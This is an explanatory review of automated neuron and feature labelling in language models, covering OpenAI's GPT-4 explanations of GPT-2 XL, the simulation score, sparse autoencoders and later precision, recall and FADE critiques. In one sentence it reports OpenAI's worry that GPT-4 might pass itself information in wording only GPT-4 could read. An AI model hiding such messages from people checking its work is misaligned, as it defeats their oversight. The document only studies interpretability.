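# Independent Assessments of Automated Explanations of Neurons and Features

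## How language models label neurons, and how OpenAI scored the labels

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe, in a sentence or a short phrase, what a small part of another neural network responds to. The practice began with image models. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to a whole language model. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), they had GPT-4 describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, and then grade the descriptions. Other laboratories took up the procedure. Researchers now use such scores to compare ways of taking a network apart, as Chen (2026) points out in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, so it matters a lot whether a high score means that the description is right. People outside the laboratories have been testing whether it does since September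 2023.

### Neurons, activations and features

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 XL passes every token through 48 layers, each with 6,400 neurons of the kind OpenAI studied. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it and applies a fixed function to that sum. The result is the neuron's activation on that token, and a neuron "fires" when its activation is high. As a simple example, GPT-4 described neuron 541 in layer 5 as firing on words ending in "amy", according to the web page for *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023).

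Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they fire on several unrelated things. The usual explanation, which *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) summarises, is that a language model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons. This sharing is called superposition.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the sharing. It is a second, smaller network that takes all the activations at one point in the model and rewrites them as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Take a layer that produces only two numbers per token, and an SAE that has learned three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the layer outputs (3, 4), the SAE can rewrite this as five times the third direction and leave the other two at zero. Each learned direction is called a feature, and the 5 is that feature's activation. In the form that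 Zhang and Wang give, with $\phi(x)$ for the layer's activations on token $x$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(\phi(x) - b_d) + b_e\big)_i, \qquad \hat{\phi}(x) = b_d + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The first equation computes the activation $f_i(x)$ of feature $i$. The SAE learns the values of $W$, $b_e$ and $b_d$, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The second equation rebuilds the original $\phi(x)$ as $\hat{\phi}(x)$ by adding up the directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its activation. Training pushes $\hat{\phi}(x)$ towards $\phi(x)$ while keeping most of the $f_i(x)$ at zero. The number of features, $m$, is much larger than the number of input activations.

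On Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features, one of the 32,768 features of an SAE trained on layer 10 of GPT-2 small has the label 'occurrences of the name "Neil"'. Another feature on the site activates to different degrees on related tokens. Its activation is 37.47 on the token "Randy", 28.28 on "andy" in one mention of a man called Randy Ubillos, and 22.56 on the "andy" of "dandy". Someone who saw only the first value might well call this a feature for the name Randy.

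The labelling procedure needs only one activation value per token, which both neurons and features have. From here on, "unit" means either a neuron or a feature.

Before 2023, people mostly found out what a unit does by reading the texts on which it fired. OpenAI said it automated this work because manual inspection is hard to scale to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. Even GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, in 48 layers of 6,400. At five minutes per neuron, one person would need 25,600 hours to label them all, or about thirteen years of full-time work.

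### From activations to a sentence

The procedure involves three roles. The subject model, here GPT-2 XL, contains the units to be explained. The explainer writes the explanations. The scorer, which Bills and colleagues call the simulator, predicts activations from an explanation. GPT-4 was both explainer and scorer.

Lee and colleagues, who worked with OpenAI's released code, describe how the process starts. The OpenAI team took 60,000 random excerpts from GPT-2 XL's training data, each 64 tokens long, ran them through the model and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron they then picked the five excerpts containing the highest single activations. (The course notes of Atkinson and Feucht (2024), *Automated Interpretability*, give 50,000 texts and the top 20 instead, but Lee and colleagues and a later group that reused the data both report five.)

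GPT-4 received these excerpts as a list of tokens, one per line, each followed by a tab and its activation. A few solved examples came first and showed the kind of answer the team wanted. With those examples, the average prompt was more than 2,300 tokens long, and most of it was numbers and separators. GPT-4 then completed a sentence saying what the neuron responds to. In a sample from OpenAI's release, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works*, the explanation was that the neuron responds to references to movies, characters and entertainment.

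Some of the neurons the team singled out are subtler than that. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024) lists several: one fires on "had" when the sentence is about how things might have gone differently, one on "together" only after "get", one when a sequence such as 1, 2, 3, 5 breaks its pattern, and one where the next word is likely to be "from".

OpenAI showed GPT-4 only the five strongest excerpts because this worked best by OpenAI's own measure. According to Pichat and colleagues' summary of the results, adding more top excerpts hardly helped, and including weaker activations lowered the scores. They still consider the choice a partial limitation because it hides the variety of tokens on which a neuron fires, and in their own work they look at each neuron's 100 most activating tokens. For example, if all five excerpts for the "Randy" feature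 contain the full name, the explainer has no evidence about "dandy" in its prompt.

### The simulation score

An explanation can sound right and be wrong. When Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4 the activations of neuron 541 in a different format, it answered "adjectives related to texture", which describes "creamy" but misses the "amy" ending. The project page lists a human rating of 2.6 out of 5 for that answer and 4.2 for "words ending in 'amy'". Nobody can collect human ratings for 307,200 neurons, so Bills and colleagues needed an automatic test.

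Their test treats the explanation as a basis for prediction. The scorer receives the explanation and some text, but none of the neuron's activations on that text, and estimates the activation on each token. The text consists of excerpts that the explainer has not seen. If the explanation is good, the estimates should rise and fall with the real values. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the two:

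$$r = \frac{\sum_{t} (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_{t} (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{t} (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

Here $a_t$ is the real activation on token $t$, $\hat{a}_t$ is the scorer's estimate, and the bars stand for averages. A score of 1 means the estimates follow the real values exactly, up to scale, and 0 means no linear relation. Chen, who checked OpenAI's released code, notes that the sums run over the pooled tokens of all the excerpts, so the score is not an average of separate excerpt scores.

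Suppose the explanation is "movement involving the feet", and the test text is the ten-token sentence "She ran home, then danced until the guests left". The activations below are invented, and the real and predicted columns both have a mean of 2.

| Token | Real | Predicted | Real minus mean | Predicted minus mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| ran | 8 | 10 | 6 | 8 | 48 |
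| home | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| , | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| then | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| danced | 10 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 24 |
| until | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| the | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| guests | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| left | 0 | 5 | −2 | 3 | −6 |

The products add up to 90. The squared deviations add up to 128 for the real values and 110 for the predictions, so the score is 90 / √(128 × 110), or about 0.76. The scorer's main mistake is on "left", which is a kind of movement but doesn't activate this neuron. If it had predicted 0 there, the score would have been about 0.87.

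Multiplying all the predictions by ten, or adding 3 to each of them, would not change the score, because correlation ignores scale and starting point. A high score therefore requires predicting where the neuron fires and how its peaks compare with one another, but not the absolute size of the activations. The square of the score is the share of the variation in the real activations that the predictions account for after the best linear rescaling: about 58% for a score of 0.76, 64% for 0.8 and 2% for 0.15.

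OpenAI's scoring method requires the probabilities that the model gives to its possible answers, as well as the answer itself. Lee and colleagues could not get those probabilities for GPT-4 through OpenAI's public interface in 2023, so they used GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct as their scorer. Their scores are therefore not fully comparable with OpenAI's.

Correlation was the cheaper of two measures. Atkinson and Feucht describe the other, ablation scoring, as the gold standard. The idea is to overwrite the neuron's real activations with the scorer's predictions while the model is running, and to see how far the model's output moves. For a text $x$, let $m(x)$ be the model's predicted probabilities for each next token, $s(x)$ the simulated activations and $\mu$ the neuron's mean activation. The score is then

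$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n{=}s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n{=}\mu) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\big]}$$

where $n$ is the neuron and AvgJSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, averaged over the tokens. The result is 1 if the swap leaves the output as it was, and 0 if the predictions do no better than holding the neuron at its mean. This is expensive to compute, and the team found that the correlation tracked it reasonably well, so the published scores are nearly all correlations. They also asked people to compare explanations, partly out of worry that GPT-4 might be passing itself information in wording that only GPT-4 could use. People did tend to prefer the explanations that scored higher.

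### Which texts to score on

Randomly sampled text works badly for testing explanations, because most units rarely fire. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles and is active on about 0.01% of tokens. If the active tokens fall independently, five random excerpts of 64 tokens each have roughly a 97% chance of containing none of them between them. The real activations are then all zero, so the formula divides by zero and the explanation goes untested. With a GPT-2 neuron, whose activations are rarely exactly zero, the correlation would mostly measure noise.

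Bills and colleagues dealt with this by top-and-random sampling. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) describes the scorer as predicting each neuron's activity on ten excerpts, five from the texts that activate the neuron most strongly and five drawn at random. The correlation then covers 640 tokens. The top excerpts ensure that the neuron fires somewhere in the sample, and the random ones lower the score of an explanation so broad that the scorer predicts activity everywhere.

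Atkinson and Feucht mention a second motive for scoring partly on the texts that activate a neuron most strongly. A polysemantic neuron may have no short explanation that covers everything it does, but its strongest activations often share a theme. Including those texts shows how the method might do if somebody solved the problem of many meanings. Top-and-random scores are higher than scores on random text alone.

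Half of the sample is chosen for extreme activations, and the neuron is mostly inactive in the other half, so an explanation can score well without being right about moderate activations. For the best neurons, OpenAI therefore claimed only that an explanation scoring at least 0.8 accounts, in GPT-4's estimation, for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior".

### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 of them, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or more. OpenAI wrote that "the vast majority of our explanations score poorly" and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. Lee and colleagues found that the thousand best-scoring neurons are mostly in the early layers.

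The average score was low. Pichat and colleagues give it as 0.15. Chen got 0.160 for a random sample of 400 neurons, using GPT-4's published predictions, and Atkinson and Feucht quote 0.147 for layer 10. The last two figures come from top-and-random scoring, which gives higher scores than the other kind of sampling. An explanation that scores 0.15 accounts for about 2% of the variation in a neuron's activations.

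Contractors also wrote explanations, to give the team a human baseline. In its announcement, OpenAI said that GPT-4's explanations were worse than the human ones but did not say by how much. Pichat and colleagues report that the human explanations also scored low, which suggests that a better explainer alone would not have made the method work. Some neurons may have no short description. Lee and colleagues think this is part of the problem, and that the rest is the method's failure to find descriptions that do exist. The scorer can also misapply a correct explanation, and OpenAI found that even its best scorers had not reached human performance. A low score alone therefore does not show which of these problems caused it.

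Larger explainer models wrote slightly better explanations, but explanations of neurons in larger subject models scored much lower. In Atkinson and Feucht's summary, the scores "plummet." OpenAI suggested that later layers may be harder to explain, and scores do fall with depth inside GPT-2 XL. The drop with subject model size was probably the most discouraging result in the paper, because the technique's stated purpose was to find safety problems in OpenAI's largest models. Scores rose when the team trained subject models with different activation functions, and when GPT-4 revised its explanations using counterexamples. The team also wrote a set of neuron puzzles, which are made-up activation patterns with known right answers.

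OpenAI released the code and, for each neuron, top-activating, random and intermediate text samples, the real activations, the explanation and GPT-4's token-by-token predictions of the activations. Outsiders can therefore recompute a score without paying for GPT-4, which is a large part of why so much of the later criticism concerns GPT-2 XL, a model that hardly anyone still uses.

OpenAI's stored GPT-2 activations are slightly off, so rerunning the original model will give slightly different values. OpenAI disclosed the error on 30 August 2023 in a notice added to the code repository, of which Ecosyste.ms keeps a copy. The team had run the GPT-2 models with an optimised version of GELU, the function that turns a neuron's input into its activation, instead of GPT-2's original version. For GPT-2 small, whose neurons OpenAI had explained in a separate release that July, the median error was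 0.0090, the 99th percentile 0.0839 and the 99.9th percentile 0.1736. The notice gives no figures for GPT-2 XL. Errors of this size are unlikely to change a correlation much when it depends mostly on a few high activations, but they could matter for weak activations.

### The limits OpenAI conceded

OpenAI's announcement listed several weaknesses of the method. The first was that a short explanation may be unable to describe a neuron that represents many distinct concepts, or a single concept for which people have no word. The team had also noticed that explanations tended to be too broad, naming a general category when the neuron responded to something narrower. Top-and-random scoring only partly detects this problem, because five random excerpts will seldom include text that fits the broad explanation but does not activate the neuron.

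The explanations also relate a neuron's activation only to the input text and leave out its effect on the rest of the network. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or might count sentences. The explanation "full stops" would score highly in either case, but it would not help anyone predict what would happen if they switched the neuron off. Ablation scoring partly addresses this by measuring the effect on the output, but it tests whether the predicted activations are good substitutes for the real ones and does not identify the neuron's function.

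The score is also a correlation over a particular collection of text. The label "adjectives related to texture", for example, would predict neuron 541 quite well on a corpus of recipes. The method does not examine the mechanism that makes a neuron fire, so OpenAI warned that even high-scoring explanations "could do very poorly on out-of-distribution texts", meaning texts unlike those in the sample. Of the limitations OpenAI conceded, this is the easiest for outsiders to test, since they need only new sentences and a copy of GPT-2 XL.

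Cost was the last item on the list. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features with the earlier methods would cost about $200,000, or about 13 cents each.

### From neurons to features

The OpenAI paper already contained a hint that neurons might be the wrong thing to explain. The team started from random directions in the activations of layer 10 and adjusted each one step by step to raise its simulation score. The directions reached an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This shows that explainable directions exist, but not that the model uses them, because the search selected only for the score.

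SAEs supply directions without that circularity, because they learn to rebuild the model's activations and use no explanations in training. From 2023 on, Anthropic and others applied the same explain-and-predict loop to SAE features, first in small models and later in Anthropic's own Claude. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* setting still runs OpenAI's prompt on features, with newer models as explainers. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), from EleutherAI's project, found features much easier to explain than neurons, even after thinning out the neurons' activations to make the comparison fairer.

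## Testing explanations on new inputs: precision and recall

OpenAI had warned that its explanations could fail on text unlike the text they came from. Within the year, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Jing Huang and four co-authors, tested this on 300 of OpenAI's best-scoring explanations. They had a language model write new sentences to fit each explanation and recorded whether the GPT-2 XL neurons activated. OpenAI had scored each explanation on some of the excerpts that most strongly activated the neuron and an equal number of random ones. Writing sentences from the explanation tests it on text that should activate the neuron but may not. The paper also includes a causal test, which changes the neurons' values inside the network.

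### Turning a sentence into a claim

Huang and colleagues treat the meaning of an explanation as a set of strings. "Years between 2000 and 2003" stands for "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003", but also for "the year before 2002" and endlessly many other phrases that pick out the same years. Nobody can test an infinite set, so they use a small sample of it. They then read the explanation as the claim that the neuron fires on all the strings in the set and on no others. With $a(q)$ for the neuron's activation on string $q$, $S$ for the set of strings that fit the explanation, and $Q$ for the test inputs, the claim is

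$$a(q) > 0 \iff q \in S \qquad \text{for every } q \in Q$$

If a string is several tokens long, the highest activation among them counts.

The claim can go wrong in either direction. In a Type I error, a string fits the explanation and the neuron doesn't fire on it, as when a neuron explained as "years" is inactive on "2001". In a Type II error, the neuron fires on a string that doesn't fit, such as "pizza". Precision falls with Type I errors and recall falls with Type II errors:

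$$\text{Precision} = \frac{|T|}{|\{q \in Q : q \in S\}|} \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{|T|}{|\{q \in Q : a(q) > 0\}|} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{Precision} \cdot \text{Recall}}{\text{Precision} + \text{Recall}}$$

$T$ is the set of inputs that fit the explanation and make the neuron fire. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two, so an explanation can't get a high F1 just by being broad enough to cover everything or narrow enough to never be wrong.

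Suppose a neuron's explanation is "days of the week". In the test set, the neuron fires on 13 of the 20 sentences that mention a day and on 13 sentences that don't. Precision is 13/20, or 0.65, recall is 13/26, or 0.50, and F1 is about 0.57.

### How they built the test sentences

To look for Type I errors, Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and then for a sentence using each one. For an explanation about appreciation, importance and overlooking, the list began with "grateful", "thankful" and "admire", and one of the sentences was "I admire the way she handled that difficult situation with grace."

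To find Type II errors, the team started from the neuron's activations instead of the explanation. They searched a large corpus for token sequences on which the neuron fires, kept the surrounding sentences, and asked GPT-3.5 whether each sequence fits the explanation. One prompt in the paper's appendix lists twenty words, including "green", "phoenix", "narrow" and "silver", and asks which are related to colour. GPT-3.5 picked green, brown, silver, white and blue.

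This makes a second language model the judge, so its mistakes could be mistaken for errors in the explanations. The team checked the data by hand and found more than 95% of the sentences valid. GPT-3.5 was weakest on explanations about spelling because it has no direct access to the letters inside a token, so the team used a small pattern-matching program for those. They also discarded sentences where it was unclear whether the string fitted the explanation.

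### Results on 300 neurons

Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of the neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8. They put the total number of such neurons at 1.7k, more than OpenAI's announcement had suggested. On average, the neuron fired on 64% of the strings that fitted its explanation (precision), and the explanation fitted 50% of the strings on which the neuron fired (recall). The mean F1 was 0.56. It fell to 0.00 when the team paired explanations with randomly chosen neurons, so the explanations do contain information about their neurons. But even these explanations, which are among OpenAI's highest-scoring, are wrong too often to rely on.

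Some of the Type I errors are hard to predict. The neuron said to fire on the names of mathematicians, scientists and artists fired on "Einstein" but not on "Stephen Hawking". Another, labelled "color-related words", fired on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta". Explanations about the form of words, such as their spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest.

Most of the Type II errors involve text with no visible connection to the explanation, but these inputs often form a coherent group, as one would expect if neurons respond to several concepts and GPT-4 found one of them. Other errors suggest that GPT-4 found a concept related to the correct one. In at least 6 of 100 explanations that the team inspected, the neuron also fired on antonyms, such as "above" when the explanation was about the word "below". For the explanation "small or minor changes, issues or improvements",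 the team wrote pairs of sentences that differ in one adjective, such as "a negligible impact on the economy" and "a drastic impact on the economy". The neuron's activations had much the same distribution for both, so it may well respond to the size of a change, whether small or large.

The neuron explained as "days of the week" is the clearest case. It also fires on "Google" and "Facebook" when they follow the word "on", and the explanation's Type I errors are days that don't follow "on". A better explanation would have mentioned the preposition, which days of the week often follow.

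Across the 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with OpenAI's score, which is barely distinguishable from zero at that sample size. All of these neurons scored between 0.8 and 1, and within that range a higher score is no reason to trust an explanation more. The score may still be informative over its whole range, because correlations shrink when one of the variables hardly varies.

### Groups of neurons

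Several neurons in a layer often have similar explanations, so they might represent the concept together. Huang and colleagues tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that they trained on extra sentences. The probe multiplies each neuron's activation by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and predicts that the input fits the explanation if the total is above zero. For each explanation, they compared the neurons whose explanations were most similar with the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

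| Neurons in the probe | Random neurons, F1 | Neurons with similar explanations, F1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.04 |

The explanations help in choosing a single neuron but are nearly useless for choosing sixteen. Huang and colleagues take the shrinking difference as a sign that the group already contains the relevant neurons by then. But sixteen random neurons also predict the concept better (0.69) than the single neuron whose explanation names it (0.60). A probe with enough inputs can find a concept almost anywhere in the layer, so a high F1 for a large group is weak evidence for the explanations of its members.

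### Why top-and-random scoring misses these errors

How can an explanation score above 0.8 and be wrong a third of the time on strings that fit it? Huang and colleagues answer with an imaginary neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is false. The five top excerpts all contain "2000", so the error shows up only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If a fraction $p$ of excerpts do, the chance that at least one of the five does is

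$$1 - (1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

For $p$ = 0.1%, this is about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, the scorer can predict every activation correctly and the explanation gets a perfect score. (The true chance of exposure is probably a little higher, because text that mentions 2000 is more likely than most to mention 2001 as well, and the top excerpts all mention 2000.)

Even a sample that includes "2001" lowers the correlation only slightly. Suppose the neuron has the same activation on one "2000" in each of the five top excerpts and is at zero on the other 635 tokens, and the scorer predicts firing on those five tokens and on one "2001". The correlation is 0.91. It falls to 0.84 with two wrong tokens and to 0.79 with three, which is the first value below the threshold for OpenAI's best group. In the precision test, by contrast, about half of the 20 generated sentences contain "2001" and the neuron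 is inactive on all of those, so precision is 0.50.

OpenAI's researchers had found a real neuron of this kind. The contribution notes of Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and with being the first to notice that explanations were too broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), a later OpenAI paper, reports that the neuron fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but that an explanation covering every "stop" still scores highly. The paper concludes that the 2023 score "disproportionately depends on recall" and predicts that the problem will get worse with larger SAEs, whose features are rarer and more specific. Estimating precision with GPT-4 as the scorer is very expensive.

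### How much the study can bear

The most obvious objection is to the firing threshold of zero. GPT-2's neurons have a small positive activation whenever their input is slightly above zero, so a neuron that peaks at 10 counts as firing at 0.01. Bills and colleagues had claimed only to explain the strongest activations, and a test that gives weak ones equal weight goes beyond that claim. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) consider every possible threshold for one of their measures. *SAGE* (2025), which presents an automated explainer for SAE features, also tests explanations on generated sentences, but a sentence passes only if it activates the feature to at least half of the highest activation in the feature's top ten examples.

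A higher threshold would not obviously have helped OpenAI's explanations. It would remove weak Type II errors and probably raise recall, but it would also lower precision by turning some successes among the generated sentences into failures. The study's results suggest that the threshold matters little. A probe on a single neuron amounts to choosing the best threshold for it (and reversing its sign if needed), and this raised mean F1 only from 0.56 to 0.60. The random pairings also support this, since their F1 would not have been 0.00 if stray weak activations were common.

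The test sentences are a more serious limitation. They are short, simple and written by a model around a single word, whereas OpenAI used 64-token excerpts of real text. Puri and colleagues object that such tests are small and often focus on whether particular tokens occur, so they suit abstract concepts poorly. Twenty sentences are few for one neuron, because at a precision of 0.64 the standard error is about 0.11. The average over 300 neurons is much more reliable. If a neuron fires on a word only in long or unusual contexts, its failure to fire on a plain sentence still counts against an explanation that mentions only the word.

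Recall depends on the choice of test inputs, because its denominator is the number of inputs on which the neuron fires, and those are a mixture of generated and corpus sentences. In the "days of the week" example above, adding 26 more corpus sentences with stray activations would cut recall from 0.50 to 0.25 without any change in the neuron or the explanation. The 0.50 is therefore useful for comparing explanations within the study, but it doesn't estimate how much of the neuron's firing in ordinary text the explanation covers.

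Testing only high scorers favours OpenAI, since an explanation that scored 0.15 would presumably do worse. EleutherAI ran a similar precision test outside this group, on 300 explanations of features from a large GPT-2 SAE. A language model wrote ten sentences from each explanation, and for a significant fraction of the explanations, none of the sentences activated the feature. EleutherAI couldn't tell whether the explanations lacked necessary context or the model was bad at writing the sentences.

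### Is English too vague?

Huang and colleagues think natural language itself is part of the problem. One of OpenAI's explanations, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", could mean that the neuron fires only on full stops, or that it fires on all such punctuation and on full stops most of all. If the neuron fires only on full stops and the test sentences are divided equally among full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, the explanation's precision is 1 on the narrow reading and 0.33 on the broad one. The explanation "Years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s" is ambiguous in the same way.

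More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations (over 90,000) contain the words "related to", which can be ambiguous. For example, "Mentions of pizza and related food items" may cover Italian food in general, the ingredients of pizza, or both. Huang and colleagues had to add a footnote to their own example, "between 2000 and 2003", because English speakers disagree about whether it includes 2000 and 2003. In conversation, people can ask each other what they meant, but the reader of a stored explanation can't. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that explainers might learn to write in stricter English, but they argue that readers would then need training to understand it, and a programming language may be a better choice.

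Their argument about vagueness is separate from their measurements, because they removed ambiguous sentences before computing precision and recall. The one-third shortfall in precision therefore comes mostly from strings that clearly fit the explanation. Vagueness would cause further errors for anyone who used the explanations without removing ambiguous sentences.

Later work shows that much of the vagueness is avoidable. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the OpenAI team tried explaining features with short token patterns that can include wildcards, instead of with English. Their method, an improved version of Neuron to Graph, starts from a text that activates a feature and shortens it from the front as long as the feature keeps at least half of its original activation. It then replaces the remaining tokens one at a time with padding, to find positions where any token will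 do. A computer can check the resulting patterns against any amount of text with very little computation. One feature's patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another's had 0.06 and 0.05. The team concedes that the method captures only very simple patterns, so for many features its explanations are exact but false.

One compromise is to keep the English explanation and translate it into a formal pattern afterwards. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used language models to turn feature descriptions into regular expressions (formal search patterns), then compared the matches with the features' activity. Roughly half of the descriptions reached an F1 of at least 99.5%, so their English was evidently precise enough. The other half matched too much text, to varying degrees. The researchers call this an informal check on a subset of their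 features, and features with such exact triggers may be unusually easy to describe.

Narrower wording can also fix a label. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labels as web development instructions. Texts written from that label did not activate the feature at all, but texts written from a label naming the programming language Dart and some of its standard objects activated it strongly. Neuronpedia labels another feature as third-person singular verbs, but its actual trigger is the word "Hates" in film titles. These two successes are hand-picked and come from a paper that promotes its own explainer, but they show that English can state the narrower claim and that the label "third-person singular verbs" was wrong rather than vague.

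### When the meaning changes with the corpus

Precise wording doesn't help if the explanation is based on unrepresentative texts. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a hypothetical feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello", in a dataset where "Tom" always follows "Hello". The explainer will probably write "Tom", and this description will get a perfect score because the scorer uses the same dataset.

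*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gave an extreme example of this two years before OpenAI's paper. BERT, a language model from Google, represents a sentence as 768 numbers, read from the final layer at a marker token that stands for the whole sentence. Each of these numbers is a "neuron" in the study. The team, also at Google, ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model and looked at which ones activated each neuron most.

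The top sentences for neuron 221 among Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described historical events. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. An explanation based on only one of these collections would have seemed convincing, but the other collections would not have supported it.

To find out how common this is, annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and noted any shared pattern. They did not know whether a set held the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in the 768-dimensional space, or randomly drawn sentences. Across the four collections, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of randomly drawn sentences. The model had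 no reason to learn the random directions, so a clear pattern in a neuron's top sentences is no evidence that the neuron stands for anything in particular.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the effect by geometry. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each collection occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest out in any direction tend to be neighbours, so they resemble each other, but which sentences these are depends on the collection. Annotators also differed in how many patterns they saw, from about 0.6 to 1.6 per set.

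Some directions have a stable meaning. The team counted how often a word's frequency steadily rises or falls as a neuron's activation increases. Within a single dataset, this held for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It held in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, which is still far more than chance would produce across all four. They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

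The result doesn't transfer directly to OpenAI's explanations, which concern single tokens and neurons inside the network's layers. The team behind the result looked only informally at earlier layers. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) gives two reasons why some neurons may not be subject to the illusion. Neurons tied to predicting one particular next token should behave alike in any context, and a very mixed corpus makes accidental patterns less likely. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still arise if a neuron's highest activations all come from one kind of text. OpenAI drew both the examples for its explanations and the excerpts for its scores from GPT-2's training text, so an explanation that holds only for that text would still score well.

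### Separating the ways a match can fail

An explanation can have a low F1 for different reasons, which the score doesn't distinguish. Puri and colleagues, most of them at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin, built *FADE* to separate these causes. It gives each explanation four scores. Three concern activations, and the fourth, faithfulness, measures the feature's effect on the model's output.

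Clarity resembles the precision half of Huang's test. A language model writes sentences from the explanation, and the score compares their activations with those of ordinary sentences from a corpus. With $P(a_c > a_n)$ for the share of pairs in which the written sentence has the higher activation,

$$\text{Clarity} = \left|\,2\,P(a_c > a_n) - 1\,\right|$$

The score is 1 if the neuron activates more on every sentence written for the concept than on every ordinary sentence, and 0 if either kind is equally likely to activate it more. It uses no firing threshold. Because it takes an absolute value, a neuron can also score high if it activates consistently less on the concept.

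Responsiveness uses the same formula on real sentences. A language model rates each as not expressing the concept, partly expressing it or clearly expressing it, and the partial cases are left out. For purity, Puri and colleagues sort the same rated sentences by activation and compute the average precision:

$$\text{Purity} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\, p_j$$

Their precision and recall are swapped relative to Huang's, because they treat the feature as a classifier of the concept. At threshold $j$, $p_j$ (recall in Huang and colleagues' terms) is the share of sentences above the threshold that express the concept, and $r_j$ is the share of concept sentences that are above it. Suppose two of four sentences express the concept. If they rank first and third by activation, purity is ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅔, or 0.83. If they rank third and fourth, behind two unrelated sentences, it is 0.42. Low purity suggests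 that the feature fires strongly on things the explanation leaves out.

One feature in the paper responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its explanation is "belt". A model asked to write about belts will seldom produce the idiom, so clarity is low. Purity and responsiveness are high because the real sentences that activate the feature contain the word. Another explanation correctly names a feature's main concept but has low purity because the feature also has other meanings. A third explanation is too broad and has low responsiveness and purity.

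The team computed the scores for about 1,000 randomly chosen units at a time in Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, and in Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for it. The averages below are for layer 20.

| Units and source of the explanations | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, explained by Puri and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Features of a 16,000-feature SAE, explained by Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
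| The same SAE, explanations from Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Features of a 65,000-feature SAE, explanations from Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

Features have purer meanings than neurons, but it is harder to describe them precisely enough to write text that activates them. The larger SAE does worse on all three scores, and Puri and colleagues suspect that its finer distinctions are harder to put into words. Their own explanations outscore Neuronpedia's, but that result warrants some caution because they used *FADE* to improve the prompts that generated their explanations.

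They also looked at explanations that the research organisation Transluce had published for neurons in Meta's Llama 3.1. A model trained on explanations with high simulation scores wrote these explanations. The 10% with the highest simulation scores were only marginally better than the rest on clarity and responsiveness, and their purity was lower. Huang and colleagues similarly found, with a different model and different measures, that choosing explanations by a high simulation score does little to remove the ones that leave out part of what the neuron does.

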